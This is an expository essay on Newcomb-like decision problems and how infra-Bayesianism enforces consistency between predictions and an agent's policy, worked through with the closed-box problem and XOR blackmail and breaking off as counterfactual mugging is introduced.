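# Newcomb-like problems and the requirement that predictions match the agent's policy

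## Policies, predictors and losses

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which what an agent observes or receives depends on its policy, the whole rule by which it acts, and not only on the actions it takes. Usually this is because a predictor studies the agent beforehand, predicts how it will behave, and sets up the situation based on that prediction. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and was published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. In that problem, the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box holding a thousand dollars. The predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone.

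Philosophers argue over Newcomb-like problems because principles of choice that agree almost everywhere else disagree there. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a more practical interest. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that other parties can copy or inspect a program. A program may well, therefore, meet someone who already knows how it will act. An agent in that position cannot compare its options by holding its surroundings fixed and changing only its choice, because the surroundings would have been different if it were the kind of agent that takes the other option.

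### Actions, observations and losses

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the consequences of what they do. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* is a primer for a theory in which each policy is evaluated by its worst case over a set of probability distributions. The primer uses the example of a bird and three levers. Stepping on a lever is an action, and seeing seeds or no seeds afterwards is an observation. Lever 1 delivers seeds with probability 0.9, lever 2 with 0.5 and lever 3 with 0.3.

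Suppose the bird takes two steps. A history is the sequence of its actions and observations, for instance "lever 1, no seeds, lever 2, seeds". A loss function assigns each history a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Here the loss is the share of steps that bring no seeds, so the example history has loss 1/2.

A policy is a rule giving the agent's action after every possible sequence of observations. One policy for the bird is to start with lever 1, stay there after seeds, and move to lever 2 after no seeds. It has three entries, one each for no observations yet, seeds, and no seeds. Past actions don't need entries because the policy and the observations determine them. Under this policy, the bird gets seeds twice with probability 0.81, seeds and then none with probability 0.09, none and then seeds with probability 0.05, and none at all with probability 0.05. Its expected loss is ½ × 0.09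 + ½ × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.12. Always staying on lever 1 gives an expected loss of 0.10, so moving away after one failure is a mistake.

Now suppose lever 1 never failed. The bird would never use its entry for "no seeds", so it could fill in that entry any way it liked without affecting how well it did. Unused entries make no difference in any ordinary environment, but they can matter when somebody reads the policy.

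### Surroundings that respond to the policy

An ordinary environment is a function that maps the history so far and the latest action to a probability distribution over the next observation. The policy is not an input. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this model to a video game, which takes in button presses and outputs pixels while the player stays outside the game. They argue that the model fails when the environment contains copies of the agent or reliable predictions of it, because the way the agent chooses is then a fact about the environment.

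*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers do not know which style it picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving presumably comes out ahead. The manufacturer then sells thousands of careful cars. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The experiment was a valid measurement of careful actions, but it could not measure what happens to a car with a careful policy.

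Predictions can depend on the agent's policy to different degrees. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) models a predictor that reads the policy and has accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1. If the policy takes an action with probability p, the predictor predicts that action with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This equals p when α = 1. When α = 0.5, it is one half whatever the policy, so the agent is in an ordinary environment.

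### The formal definition

Let A be the set of actions, O the set of observations, both finite, and H the horizon, the number of rounds of action and observation. Write $O^{<H}$ for the observation sequences shorter than H, including the empty sequence λ, and $\Delta O$ for the probability distributions over O. A policy is a function $\pi: O^{<H}\to A$, and $\Pi_H$ is the set of all such policies. A Newcomb-like problem with horizon H is then a map together with a loss function:

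$$\nu:\Pi_H\times O^{<H}\to\Delta O,\qquad L:(A\times O)^H\to[0,1].$$

Given a policy and the observations so far, ν returns a distribution over the next observation. In an ordinary environment, ν depends on the policy only through the actions already taken. In general, ν may depend on any entry of the policy, including entries for observations that never occur.

A policy and the map generate a distribution over histories, one round at a time. The policy gives the first action, ν gives a distribution over the first observation, the policy answers whatever observation arrives, and so on until round H. Multiplying along the way gives

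$$\nu^\pi(a_0o_0\dots a_{H-1}o_{H-1})=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\nu(\pi,\,o_0\dots o_{t-1})(o_t)$$

for histories in which every action is the one π prescribes, and 0 for all others. The expected loss of π is the average of L under this distribution. A policy is optimal for the problem if no other policy has a lower expected loss:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi_H}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}[L].$$

With finitely many policies there is always at least one, and there may be ties.

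*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmail case that illustrates the definition. A researcher who can predict a wealthy trading program has built a computer virus. If the researcher releases it, the program must wire the researcher $100 million within a day or lose $150 million in the resulting crash. The crash would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases the virus only when confident that the program will pay. The program has only one available action in the first of the two rounds, so its only real choice is whether to pay once the virus is out. Dividing the damage by $150 million gives losses of 2/3 for paying, 1 for refusing after a release, and 0 if the virus is not released. Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher is fallible and releases the virus against 90% of programs that would pay and 10% of those that would refuse.

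| Policy | History | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if threatened | Virus, pays | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| Pay if threatened | No virus | 0.1 | 0 |
| Refuse if threatened | Virus, refuses | 0.1 | 1 |
| Refuse if threatened | No virus | 0.9 | 0 |

Refusing is optimal because its expected loss is 0.1, compared with 0.6 for paying. It stays optimal as long as refusers encounter the virus less than two-thirds as often as payers do. With a perfect predictor, refusers never encounter the virus, and their loss is 0 because the policy specifies refusing in a situation that never occurs.

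### Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

Decision theories differ over what to average when evaluating a choice. The formulas below follow MacDermott and colleagues but use losses instead of utilities.

Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own action as evidence. It picks the action $d$ with the lowest $\mathbb{E}[L\mid D=d,\ \text{observations}]$, the loss one would expect on learning that the agent had done $d$.

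Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. It minimises $\mathbb{E}[L\mid do(D=d),\ \text{observations}]$, where $do(D=d)$ means setting the action to $d$ without changing anything the action does not cause.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses a policy before taking any observation into account and then follows it. It minimises the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[L\mid do(\pi)]$, which is not conditioned on observations. Functional decision theory is closely related.

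Once the virus is out, paying has a loss of 2/3 and refusing a loss of 1 under both causal and evidential decision theory, so both recommend paying. Updateless decision theory recommends refusing, because the policy of paying has a loss of 0.6 and the policy of refusing a loss of 0.1. Soares and Fallenstein count it against causal decision theory that, before the event, the theory itself recommends building a program that refuses. But optimality for the problem is a score for whole policies, calculated before any observation. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept every number in the table and still hold that paying is rational for a program already facing the virus. The dispute is over whether rationality is a property of the act or of the policy, which the arithmetic does not settle.

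### Logical dependence

If two pocket calculators run the same program, one in Oslo and one in Lima, both display 56 when given 7 × 8. No signal passes between them, and smashing the one in Oslo would not change the display in Lima. But we can't coherently suppose that the program, working properly, returns 54 in Oslo and 56 in Lima, because both results follow from the same computation. This kind of dependence, without any causal influence, is called logical dependence. The example relies on the principle that identical algorithms produce identical outputs, which is central to Soares and Fallenstein's account. A predictor who works through the agent's program in advance is in the same position as the second calculator.

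Their own example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. Rescaled to losses, their payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 0 | 2/3 |

Causal decision theory assigns the twin a fixed probability p of cooperating, because the agent's move cannot cause the twin's. Cooperating then has expected loss 1 − 2p/3 and defecting 2/3 − 2p/3, so defecting is better by 1/3 for every p. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's move as evidence about the twin's, so it assigns a loss of 1/3 to cooperating and 2/3 to defecting, and recommends cooperating. Updateless decision theory as Dai meant it also recommends cooperating, but to do so it must both choose a policy and treat the two programs' moves as the output of one algorithm, so that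 supposing a different output changes both moves. Cooperating is still better if the twin matches the agent's move only 90% of the time, with an expected loss of 0.4 against 0.6 for defecting.

Reasoning about such suppositions in general is an open problem. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish changing the result of compiling one program's source code, which does not affect the twin, from changing how that code compiles everywhere. People can imagine the second change, but no theory yet explains how an agent could learn from observation and experiment what its consequences would be. The map ν avoids this difficulty by taking as given how observations vary with the policy, without explaining why.

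*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) takes a similar approach. Its environment contains "dependants", parts whose policies are functions of the agent's own policy, $\pi_j=F_j(\pi_0)$. If $F_j$ is the identity function, dependant j is in effect a copy of the agent, while other functions allow looser connections.

### The consistency condition

Newcomb-like problems require the predicted policy to match the agent's actual behaviour, though informal statements of the problems tend to leave this unstated. We call this requirement the consistency condition. It holds automatically in the definition above, because the observations depend on the same π that the agent follows.

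The requirement that predictions match the agent's policy is easy to lose when modeling these problems. An agent does not know the prediction in advance, so it is natural to model its situation as a table of possible predictions and actions. Aryal and colleagues present Newcomb's problem this way, with rewards for two actions and two predictions. With a perfect predictor, only two of the four cells can occur, and the highest reward is in one of the other two. The twin table has the same defect, since the agent's best cell, with loss 0, requires two identical programs to give different outputs. Bell and colleagues deliberately use a reward function that takes an action and a policy as separate inputs and has a value even for actions that the policy never takes.

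The impossible cells do harm when an agent includes them in its reasoning. The argument that defecting is better whatever the twin does compares the losses within each column of the table, but one cell in each column cannot occur. Judging by the worst case, as infra-Bayesianism does, does not solve the problem. If the twin's move is left open, the worst-case loss is 1 for cooperating and 2/3 for defecting, so an agent that minimizes its worst-case loss defects. If the two mismatched cells are removed, the losses become 1/3 and 2/3, and the same agent cooperates. A formalism that separates predictions from actions therefore needs some other way to require that predictions match the agent's policy.

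The condition has to concern the agent's policy rather than its action. Suppose the predictor announces which action it expects, and the agent's rule is to do the opposite. Then no announcement can be right, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this contradiction by letting predictions depend on the agent's decision rule. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do after a particular observation, and that forecast can be correct for any rule.

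An agent's behaviour reveals only part of its policy. If the researcher with the virus mistakes a refuser for a payer, the virus goes out and the program's refusal exposes the mistake. If the researcher mistakes a payer for a refuser, no virus goes out, so the program never gets the chance to contradict the prediction by paying. This undetectable mistake favours the agent, so an agent that judges policies by their worst case can ignore it. In other problems an undetectable mistake hurts the agent, and then worst-case reasoning may rank the best policy no higher than a poor one.

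## Newcomb's problem with a closed box

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent makes only one choice, and the prediction is about that choice, so the agent's action always shows whether the prediction was correct. This makes it the easiest case for seeing how infra-Bayesianism enforces the consistency condition.

### Two arguments about two boxes

In Nozick's problem, the agent can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The agent knows that the predictor has an excellent record and has already either filled the closed box or left it empty.

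| | Closed box full (one-boxing predicted) | Closed box empty (two-boxing predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| **One-box** | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| **Two-box** | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

The dominance argument for two-boxing is that the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and in either case taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. The agent therefore doesn't need to know whether the box is full. A friend who could see inside it would advise taking both boxes in either case.

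The expected-value argument for one-boxing weights each outcome by its probability given the choice. If the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, one-boxers average 900,000 dollars and two-boxers 101,000. With a perfect predictor, one-boxers get 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxers 1,000.

The dominance argument compares the two rows within each column and then combines the results, so it treats the column as given. In the expected-value argument, the probability of each column depends on the row. Causal decision theory accepts the first argument, and evidential decision theory accepts the second.

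The loss in each cell of the table is its shortfall from the best cell, divided by 1,001,000. One-boxing has a loss of about 0.001 if the box is full and 1 if it is empty, while two-boxing has a loss of 0 if the box is full and about 0.999 if it is empty. An agent that considers all four cells possible and minimises its worst-case loss will two-box, because 0.999 is less than 1. As in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, including the impossible cells leads the agent to the worse choice.

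With a perfect predictor, the map ν leaves only two outcomes. A one-boxing policy leads to a million dollars and a two-boxing policy to a thousand. Since these are the only outcomes, we can replace the dollar amounts with a loss of 0 for the million and 1 for the thousand. One-boxing then has expected loss 0 and two-boxing has expected loss 1, so one-boxing is optimal for the problem. We have yet to see whether an agent can reach that result from a model in which the prediction and the action are separate.

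### Why the prediction stays open

adamShimi, in an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, credits the theory to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel and describes it as groundwork for a theory of learning when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. Kosoy gave one reason for expecting that situation in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be computationally simpler than the agent, and the agent is therefore too big to fit inside its own hypotheses. A predictor that can run the agent's whole program is at least as far out of reach.

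Such an agent has no sound basis for a probability that the predictor expects one-boxing, but it can use a set of probability distributions instead. For a simpler example, suppose the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered digit in an endless string of zeros and ones is 0. The corresponding set contains every distribution under which the odd-numbered digits are certain to be 0, however the even-numbered ones behave. If the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set, it gets a guarantee that holds for any even-numbered digits.

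Leaving the prediction open in this way brings back the four-cell table, so the model needs a way to neutralise the two cells where the prediction is wrong. Infra-Bayesianism does this by allowing probabilities to sum to less than one.

### Contributions and supracontributions

A contribution on a finite set X is a function that gives each element a number from 0 to 1, with a total of at most 1:

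$$\theta:X\to[0,1],\qquad \sum_{x\in X}\theta(x)\le 1.$$

If the total is 1, the contribution is an ordinary probability distribution. If the total is less than 1, the difference is the probability of a contradiction. In the extreme case, the zero contribution assigns 0 to everything and represents a situation that cannot arise.

The expected loss is the usual weighted sum, $\mathbb{E}_\theta[L]=\sum_x\theta(x)L(x)$. Suppose a contribution assigns 0.5 to receiving the million and 0.3 to receiving the thousand. Its expected loss on the coarse scale is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The missing 0.2 adds nothing, as if it had loss 0. Ordinary conditioning would rescale 0.5 and 0.3 to sum to 1, which would give an expected loss of 0.375, but the weights are not rescaled here.

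A supracontribution is a set Θ of contributions that meets four requirements. It contains the zero contribution. It is closed, so it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. It is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. It is also downward closed: along with any θ, it contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ. The expected loss under a supracontribution is the worst among its members:

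$$\mathbb{E}_\Theta[L]=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathbb{E}_\theta[L].$$

Meeting these requirements never changes the worst-case expected loss. A mixture cannot have a higher expected loss than the worst of the contributions it mixes, and since losses are never negative, removing probability cannot raise the expected loss. A modeller can therefore list the few contributions that matter and add the others afterwards. Adding them gives every set a standard form, so that any two different supracontributions have different worst-case expected losses under some loss function.

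One can also think of a supracontribution as a set to which distributions belong by degrees. A distribution's degree is the largest p for which p times that distribution is in the set. For example, if the set contains a fair coin's distribution multiplied by 0.8 but not by anything larger, the fair coin belongs to degree 0.8. In an ordinary set of distributions, every degree is either 0 or 1. Newcomb's problem with a closed box needs only the two extremes, complete contradiction and no contradiction. XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging also use the degrees in between.

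### The model, step by step

Each hidden state of the model stores a predicted policy and the observations so far, but the agent sees only the latest observation. The policy $\pi_1$ is to one-box, and $\pi_2$ is to two-box. Before the agent observes anything, the state is either $(\pi_1,\lambda)$ or $(\pi_2,\lambda)$.

The starting supracontribution contains the distribution that puts all probability on $(\pi_1,\lambda)$, the one that puts all probability on $(\pi_2,\lambda)$, every mixture of the two, and every contribution below any of these. This differs from giving each prediction a probability of one half, which is only one distribution in the set.

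Next the agent acts. Let $a_1$ be one-boxing and $a_2$ two-boxing, and let $T(s,a)$ be the supracontribution over next states when the agent takes action a in state s. Writing $\delta_s$ for certainty of state s and a downward arrow for "together with everything below it", the four cases are

$$\begin{aligned}
T((\pi_1,\lambda),a_1)&=\{\delta_{(\pi_1,\text{million})}\}^{\downarrow}, & T((\pi_1,\lambda),a_2)&=\{0\},\\
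T((\pi_2,\lambda),a_2)&=\{\delta_{(\pi_2,\text{thousand})}\}^{\downarrow}, & T((\pi_2,\lambda),a_1)&=\{0\}.
\end{aligned}$$

If the agent's action matches the stored prediction, it leads to the outcome that the problem specifies for that policy. Otherwise, the history ends there and contributes zero.

The same method works for any Newcomb-like problem with a finite horizon. After each observation, the model compares the agent's action with the stored policy's action for that situation. If they match, the stored policy is unchanged and ν gives the distribution over the next observation. If they differ, the model returns the zero contribution. The model needs access only to the agent's actions, not to the policy that produces them.

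A copolicy σ chooses among the options that the sets leave open. It maps the states and actions so far to a contribution over the next state, which must come from the starting supracontribution at the outset and from $T(s,a)$ after the agent takes action a in state s. The copolicy is like an opponent who wants to maximize the agent's loss but has to obey the model. A policy and a copolicy together generate a contribution over histories, and the policy's worst-case loss is the highest expected loss that any copolicy can produce.

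With a closed box, the opponent's only decision of any consequence is the initial prediction. That leaves four pairings.

| Prediction | Agent's action | Resulting contribution | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1 on "one-box, million" | 0 |
| Two-box | One-box | Zero contribution | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | Zero contribution | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1 on "two-box, thousand" | 1 |

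One-boxing has a worst-case loss of max(0, 0) = 0, and two-boxing has a worst-case loss of max(0, 1) = 1. These are the same losses as in the original problem, so the infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes.

Against a one-boxer, the opponent is indifferent on this scale, since both predictions produce a loss of 0. On the finer scale, a correct prediction produces a loss of 0.001 and a wrong one still produces 0, so the opponent predicts correctly. Against a two-boxer, a correct prediction produces the larger loss on either scale. The model does not require the opponent to be accurate, but the opponent predicts correctly because the agent incurs no loss when a prediction contradicts the agent's policy.

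### Why a contradiction has to cost nothing

If contradictions had some other loss c, then on the finer scale one-boxing would have a worst-case loss of max(0.001, c) and two-boxing would have a worst-case loss of max(0.999, c). The agent would still one-box for any c below 0.999, so the exact value may seem unimportant.

It affects how much the agent thinks the game is worth. With c = 0.5, the opponent's best move against a one-boxer is to predict two-boxing, so the agent expects a loss of 0.5 from a situation that cannot occur. If the agent is offered 700,000 dollars to stay out of the game, it will accept because the offer has a loss of only about 0.3, even though it would have won a million dollars by playing.

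The opponent has no incentive to predict wrongly only if the agent's loss from a contradiction, c, is no greater than its loss from a correct prediction. The rule has to work for every loss function with values between 0 and 1. For some of these, the best policy has a loss of 0 when the predictor is right, so c must be 0.

### Playing the game repeatedly

When an episode ends, the model returns to its starting supracontribution, and the prediction for the next episode is again undetermined. An agent may one-box on Monday and two-box on Tuesday, so the predictor has to make a new prediction each day.

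If the Monday prediction stayed in force on Tuesday, an agent that one-boxes on Monday and two-boxes on Tuesday could exploit the model. A stored prediction of one-boxing would be wrong on Tuesday, and a stored prediction of two-boxing would be wrong on Monday. Either way, the entire two-day history would be a contradiction and drop out of the calculation. The agent's worst-case loss would be 0, the same as for an agent that always one-boxes, and strictly lower on the finer scale. If the opponent instead makes a fresh prediction on Tuesday, it predicts one-boxing on Monday and two-boxing on Tuesday. The agent's losses are then 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2, while always one-boxing gives a mean loss of 0 over any number of days.

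The repeated game also allows the agent to learn. It might treat this model as one hypothesis among several and find out from experience which is true. Its regret under a given hypothesis is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best policy. To have low regret under this model over many episodes, the agent must learn to one-box. This requirement constrains learners but doesn't provide a method for building an efficient one.

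In the AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves" Newcomb's problem and related ones such as counterfactual mugging. The claim holds for the closed box, but this is an easy test, and the harder problems are better evidence for or against the theory. For the agent, the closed-box model is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box yields a million and taking both yields a thousand. A simple learner that tries each action and averages the results will also learn this, provided the predictor foresees what the learner actually does each time.

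### Nirvana

The early version of the theory handled contradictions by adding an imaginary state called Nirvana. The modeller writes one environment for each possible policy, with that policy hard-coded as the prediction. If the agent ever acts differently from the prediction, it goes to Nirvana and stays there. Nirvana is extremely good for the agent, so an opponent trying to hurt the agent will avoid any environment that sends it there.

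Nirvana has two versions. In one, it brings infinite reward, which is a loss of minus infinity and so falls outside the 0-to-1 loss scale. In the other, it brings the maximal ordinary reward forever, which is a loss of 0 at every later step. With a closed box, both versions lead to the same decision. A wrong prediction is certain to be revealed, so in both versions the opponent predicts two-boxing against a two-boxer, and a one-boxer can count on at least the million.

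Infinite and maximal reward give different results when a wrong prediction has only some chance of being revealed. Infinite reward deters the opponent if that chance is above zero. Maximal reward deters the opponent only if the agent's expected gain from reaching Nirvana outweighs the expected harm from the wrong prediction when it isn't revealed. The infinite version therefore reproduces the recommendations of updateless decision theory in more problems. But it is dangerous in an agent that is unsure which hypothesis is true, because any chance of infinite reward under a hypothesis with a tiny prior probability outweighs all the rewards possible under the other hypotheses.

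Contributions make the Nirvana state unnecessary. The new model replaces the transition to Nirvana with a transition to nothing, and the missing probability counts as loss 0. A modeller who prefers ordinary probability distributions can put the state back, assign loss 0 to every history that reaches it, and get the same results.

### Could one just cross out the impossible cells?

Critics of Nirvana find it artificial. The modeller gives the impossible cells an extremely high value so that they never determine the worst case, but could simply cross them out instead. These critics argue that the theory contributes nothing to solving Newcomb's problem, because the modeller has already put in the answer that the theory seems to produce.

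The critics are right that crossing out the two mismatched cells works for the closed box, since the worst-case losses are still 0 and 1. And every treatment of the problem has to include the predictor's accuracy somewhere, because the problem stipulates it.

Crossing out by hand, however, requires someone who can compare the agent's whole policy with the whole prediction. The zero contribution performs the deletion within an ordinary environment model, which receives only actions, by checking each action as it comes. An agent can then plan with the model and weigh it against rival hypotheses, as it would with any other environment.

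The two procedures are also not always equivalent. Crossing out predictions by hand could remove every prediction that differs from the agent's policy in any situation. The check on actions removes only predictions that the agent contradicts in situations it actually reaches, which is too few when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. The critics' complaint is stronger in that case, because crossing out by hand would do better.

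### Where the reward for contradictions comes from

Later work on the theory gave a reason for rewarding contradictions that doesn't involve predictors. It distinguishes between third-person and first-person hypotheses. A third-person hypothesis describes a world that includes the agent, whose actions are facts about that world like any others. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's action or policy as an input and returns what follows from it. To make a choice using a third-person hypothesis, an agent must translate it into a first-person one. The obvious way is to update, for each available option, on the agent choosing that option.

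To update a probability distribution, one normally discards the possibilities that do not fit the new fact and then scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. A Bayesian with several hypotheses can skip the scaling, leaving the prior weight on each hypothesis unchanged and using whatever probability remains within it. Every expected loss then shrinks by the same factor, so the agent's ranking of options stays the same.

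With a set of distributions and a worst-case rule, scaling up each distribution separately would erase useful information about how much probability each one gave the new fact. The theory therefore leaves out the scaling, but it then needs a rule for what loss to assign to the discarded probability. Suppose one distribution gave the new fact a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8. If discarded probability counted as loss 1, the first distribution would start with a loss of 0.8 and the second with 0.2, so the worst case would depend mostly on the distribution that gave the fact less probability. If discarded probability counts as loss 0, the first distribution can produce a loss of at most 0.2 and the second up to 0.8, so the distribution that gave the fact more probability has more influence, as it should.

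In Newcomb's problem, the third-person hypothesis contains two worlds, one where the predictor expects one-boxing and the agent one-boxes, and another where the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. Updating on one-boxing leaves the first world unchanged and turns the second into the zero contribution. Updating on two-boxing does the reverse. These updates give the table of four pairings without adding a Nirvana state.

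I would count this as a good answer to the charge that the reward is arbitrary.

Assigning a value of 0 to discarded probability is still a choice, but the reason for it applies to updating on any fact. Including only those two worlds assumes the predictor's accuracy, so the derivation does not explain it.

The example also shows why the prediction has to stay open. Suppose the third-person hypothesis were a single distribution, with probability q that the predictor expects one-boxing and the agent one-boxes, and probability 1 − q that the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. On the finer scale, updating without rescaling gives one-boxing a loss of q/1001 and two-boxing a loss of 1000(1 − q)/1001. Two-boxing therefore has the lower loss once q exceeds 1000/1001. An agent nearly certain that it would one-box would then two-box, only because it considered two-boxing so unlikely.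 With infinite reward the problem is worse, since any q strictly between 0 and 1 gives both options an infinite expected reward. The open set avoids these problems because it always contains a distribution that assigns probability 1 to the option the agent is considering.

### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

An evidential decision theorist who gives no credence to wrong predictions calculates a loss of 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. Infra-Bayesianism gives the same losses, so in the closed-box case it amounts to evidential decision theory with extra formalism.

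The calculations differ in two ways that the closed-box problem does not show. Evidential decision theory disregards the branches that the agent's observations have ruled out, which is why the two theories give different answers in counterfactual mugging. It also rescales probabilities after conditioning on an action, so it is undefined unless the agent assigns that action a nonzero probability. The infra-Bayesian agent does not need to predict its own choice.

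In the cosmic ray problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, an agent can go left, with a loss of 0.6, or right, with a loss of 0.5. Very rarely, a cosmic ray flips its choice and corrupts its later decisions, for a loss of 1. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left and believes that if it goes right, a cosmic ray will be the reason. Its expected loss conditional on going right is therefore 1, so evidential decision theory recommends going left. The agent goes left, which makes its forecast come true, and it never finds out that going right was better.

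If an infra-Bayesian agent receives that same forecast as a single distribution, its loss is 0.999 × 0.6 = 0.5994 for left and 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 for right. The agent goes right, but its reasoning is bad because the same arithmetic would favour any disaster it was sure it would never cause.

A better model contains two distributions, one for each action the agent might intend, and in each a ray reverses the choice with probability 0.001. For going left, the two losses are 0.5994 and 0.001. For going right, they are 0.001 and 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995. The worst cases are 0.5994 for left and 0.4995 for right, so the agent goes right, this time because that path is better. If going right did cause cosmic rays, the set would instead contain one distribution in which the agent goes left unharmed and another in which it goes right and a ray strikes. The worst cases would then be 0.6 for left and 1 for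 right, so the agent would go left.

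## XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging

With a closed box, the agent's only action always shows whether the prediction was right, so a wrong prediction removes the whole history from the calculation. But in XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, chance decides whether the agent ever faces the choice that the predictor forecast, so a wrong prediction is revealed on some branches but not others. Only the branches that reveal the error are removed. The rest keep their probability and their losses, and an opponent who chooses the prediction can try to exploit them.

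### The termite letter

A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost its owner a million dollars. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict perfectly how the owner would respond to a letter asking for a thousand dollars. In the letter, the blackmailer claims that either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both (an "exclusive or", abbreviated XOR). The blackmailer sends the letter if and only if this claim is true.

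An owner who would pay receives the letter whenever the house has no termites, which is 99% of the time. An owner who would refuse receives it only when the house is infested. Let the loss be 0 for no expense, 0.001 for paying the thousand dollars and 1 for losing the million. The expected losses are then

$$\text{pay: }\ 0.99\times0.001+0.01\times1=0.01099,\qquad \text{refuse: }\ 0.99\times0+0.01\times1=0.01.$$

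Both sums include the same 0.01 probability of termites, because neither policy affects whether there are termites. Payers also hand over $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, so refusing is better by an average of $990.

Evidential decision theory recommends paying. An owner holding the letter knows that the blackmailer's claim is true. If she learned that she would pay, she could conclude that there were no termites, for a loss of 0.001. Learning that she would refuse would imply termites, for a loss of 1. Paying is therefore better news, although it has no effect on whether there are termites. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, since the termites are either there or not and paying costs a thousand dollars in both cases. This reverses Newcomb's problem, where evidential decision theory picked the optimal action and causal decision theory did not.

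The evidential owner's preferences are also inconsistent over time. Before any letter could arrive, she would calculate the same 0.01099 and 0.01 as anyone else and spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, but when the letter comes, she wants to pay.

Soares and Fallenstein described an earlier form of the problem with higher stakes. A trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a corporate scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the program asks for $100 million under a similar rule. A program that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. They chose the case to answer the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued in 1984 that evidential reasoners who know themselves well enough will usually avoid this kind of mistake. Self-knowledge doesn't help much here because the researcher's rule ties the scandal to what the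 program does, so the program's response is still evidence about the scandal unless the program is already certain how it will respond.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) claims that agents following its theory resist extortion in blackmail problems. The infra-Bayesian agent also refuses, but it has to derive its refusal from a model that does not fix the prediction.

### Losing part of the probability

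As with the closed box, the model stores a predicted policy chosen by an imagined opponent, and any action that conflicts with this policy leads to the zero contribution. An owner who receives no letter has no decision to make, so she cannot conflict with the prediction.

| Owner's policy | Prediction | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Probability left | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
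| Pay | Pay | No letter, loss 1 | Letter, loss 0.001 | 1 | 0.01099 |
| Pay | Refuse | Letter, contradiction | No letter, loss 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Refuse | Pay | No letter, loss 1 | Letter, contradiction | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Letter, loss 1 | No letter, loss 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Suppose the owner would pay and the opponent predicts refusal. If there are termites, the letter arrives and she pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this 1% of cases is ruled out. In the other 99%, no letter comes, so she never contradicts the prediction and loses nothing. The opponent therefore does better by predicting payment, and her worst-case expected loss is 0.01099.

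Suppose she would refuse and the opponent predicts payment. The letter arrives whenever the house has no termites, but she then refuses, which contradicts the prediction, so 99% of the probability disappears. In the remaining 1%, the house is infested and no letter arrives, which has the same loss as an infested house with a letter. Her worst-case loss is 0.01 whichever prediction the opponent makes. The model therefore gives both policies the same losses as in the original problem, and she refuses. This holds however many times the problem is repeated.

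The mismatched pairings also show how a distribution can belong to a set by degrees. For the paying policy, the distribution that makes "no letter, no termites" certain belongs to the resulting supracontribution to degree 0.99. The remaining 0.01 is the probability that the owner would have proved the blackmailer's prediction wrong.

The loss of 0 for contradictions matters a great deal here. With a closed box, by contrast, the agent would still take one box if a contradiction had a loss of 0.9. If a contradiction in the termite problem had loss c, the refuser's worst case would rise to 0.01 + 0.99c, because a wrong prediction of payment turns 99% of the probability into contradictions. The payer's worst case would stay at 0.01099. If c were above 0.001, the agent would therefore pay the blackmailer to avoid a situation that cannot arise.

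### Counterfactual mugging

In XOR blackmail, the optimal policy is also the one that causal decision theory recommends. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a problem where it has no such ally. An honest and perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. (Nesov has the predictor ask after tails, which makes no difference.)

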